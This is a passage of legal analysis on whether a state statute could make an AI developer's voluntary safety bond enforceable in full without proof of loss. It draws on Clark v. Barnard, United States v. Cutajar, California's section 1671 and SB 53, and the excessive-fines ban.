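The strongest protection is a statute. In 1869 Rhode Island allowed the Boston, Hartford & Erie Railroad to extend its line if it posted a $100,000 bond to finish by the start of 1872. The company backed the bond with a certificate of debt from the city of Boston. It went bankrupt in 1870 without building any of the extension, and the people handling its bankruptcy asked for the money back, arguing that the state had lost nothing.

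In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), the U.S. Supreme Court awarded Rhode Island the full $100,000 bond, although it accepted that the state had suffered no loss. The Court reasoned that the state could never have suffered a measurable loss and that both sides must have known this, so demanding a bond that covered only proven losses would have been "a vain and senseless thing". The Court also held that the legislature had set the sum as a penalty for failing to perform a legal duty, so courts had no power to reduce it.

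This closely resembles a safety bond whose obligee loses nothing while the public bears the risk. The judges in the City of Rye case later cited the precedent and wrote that they would undoubtedly have upheld the city's bond if a statute had authorized it.

A statute has to be clear about what it authorizes, though. In *United States v. Cutajar* (Second Circuit, 1895), a customs law required importers without a certified invoice to post a bond. The court held that the bond covered only the actual damage caused by the missing invoice.

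A state that wanted enforceable safety bonds should therefore set the schedule of forfeitures by law and provide that each sum is due in full without proof of loss. In California, such a law would also displace section 1671, which doesn't apply when another statute sets the standard for a particular kind of contract. SB 53 does neither, so it wouldn't help make a developer's voluntary bond enforceable.

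If the state kept the money, the developer could still invoke the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines. In 1998 the Supreme Court used that ban to stop the federal government from keeping $357,144 that a traveler had failed to report when leaving the country, because the forfeiture was grossly disproportionate to the offense. A legislature would struggle to defend a $2 billion forfeiture for a late report, but could defend it much more easily if the developer had hidden a long lapse.
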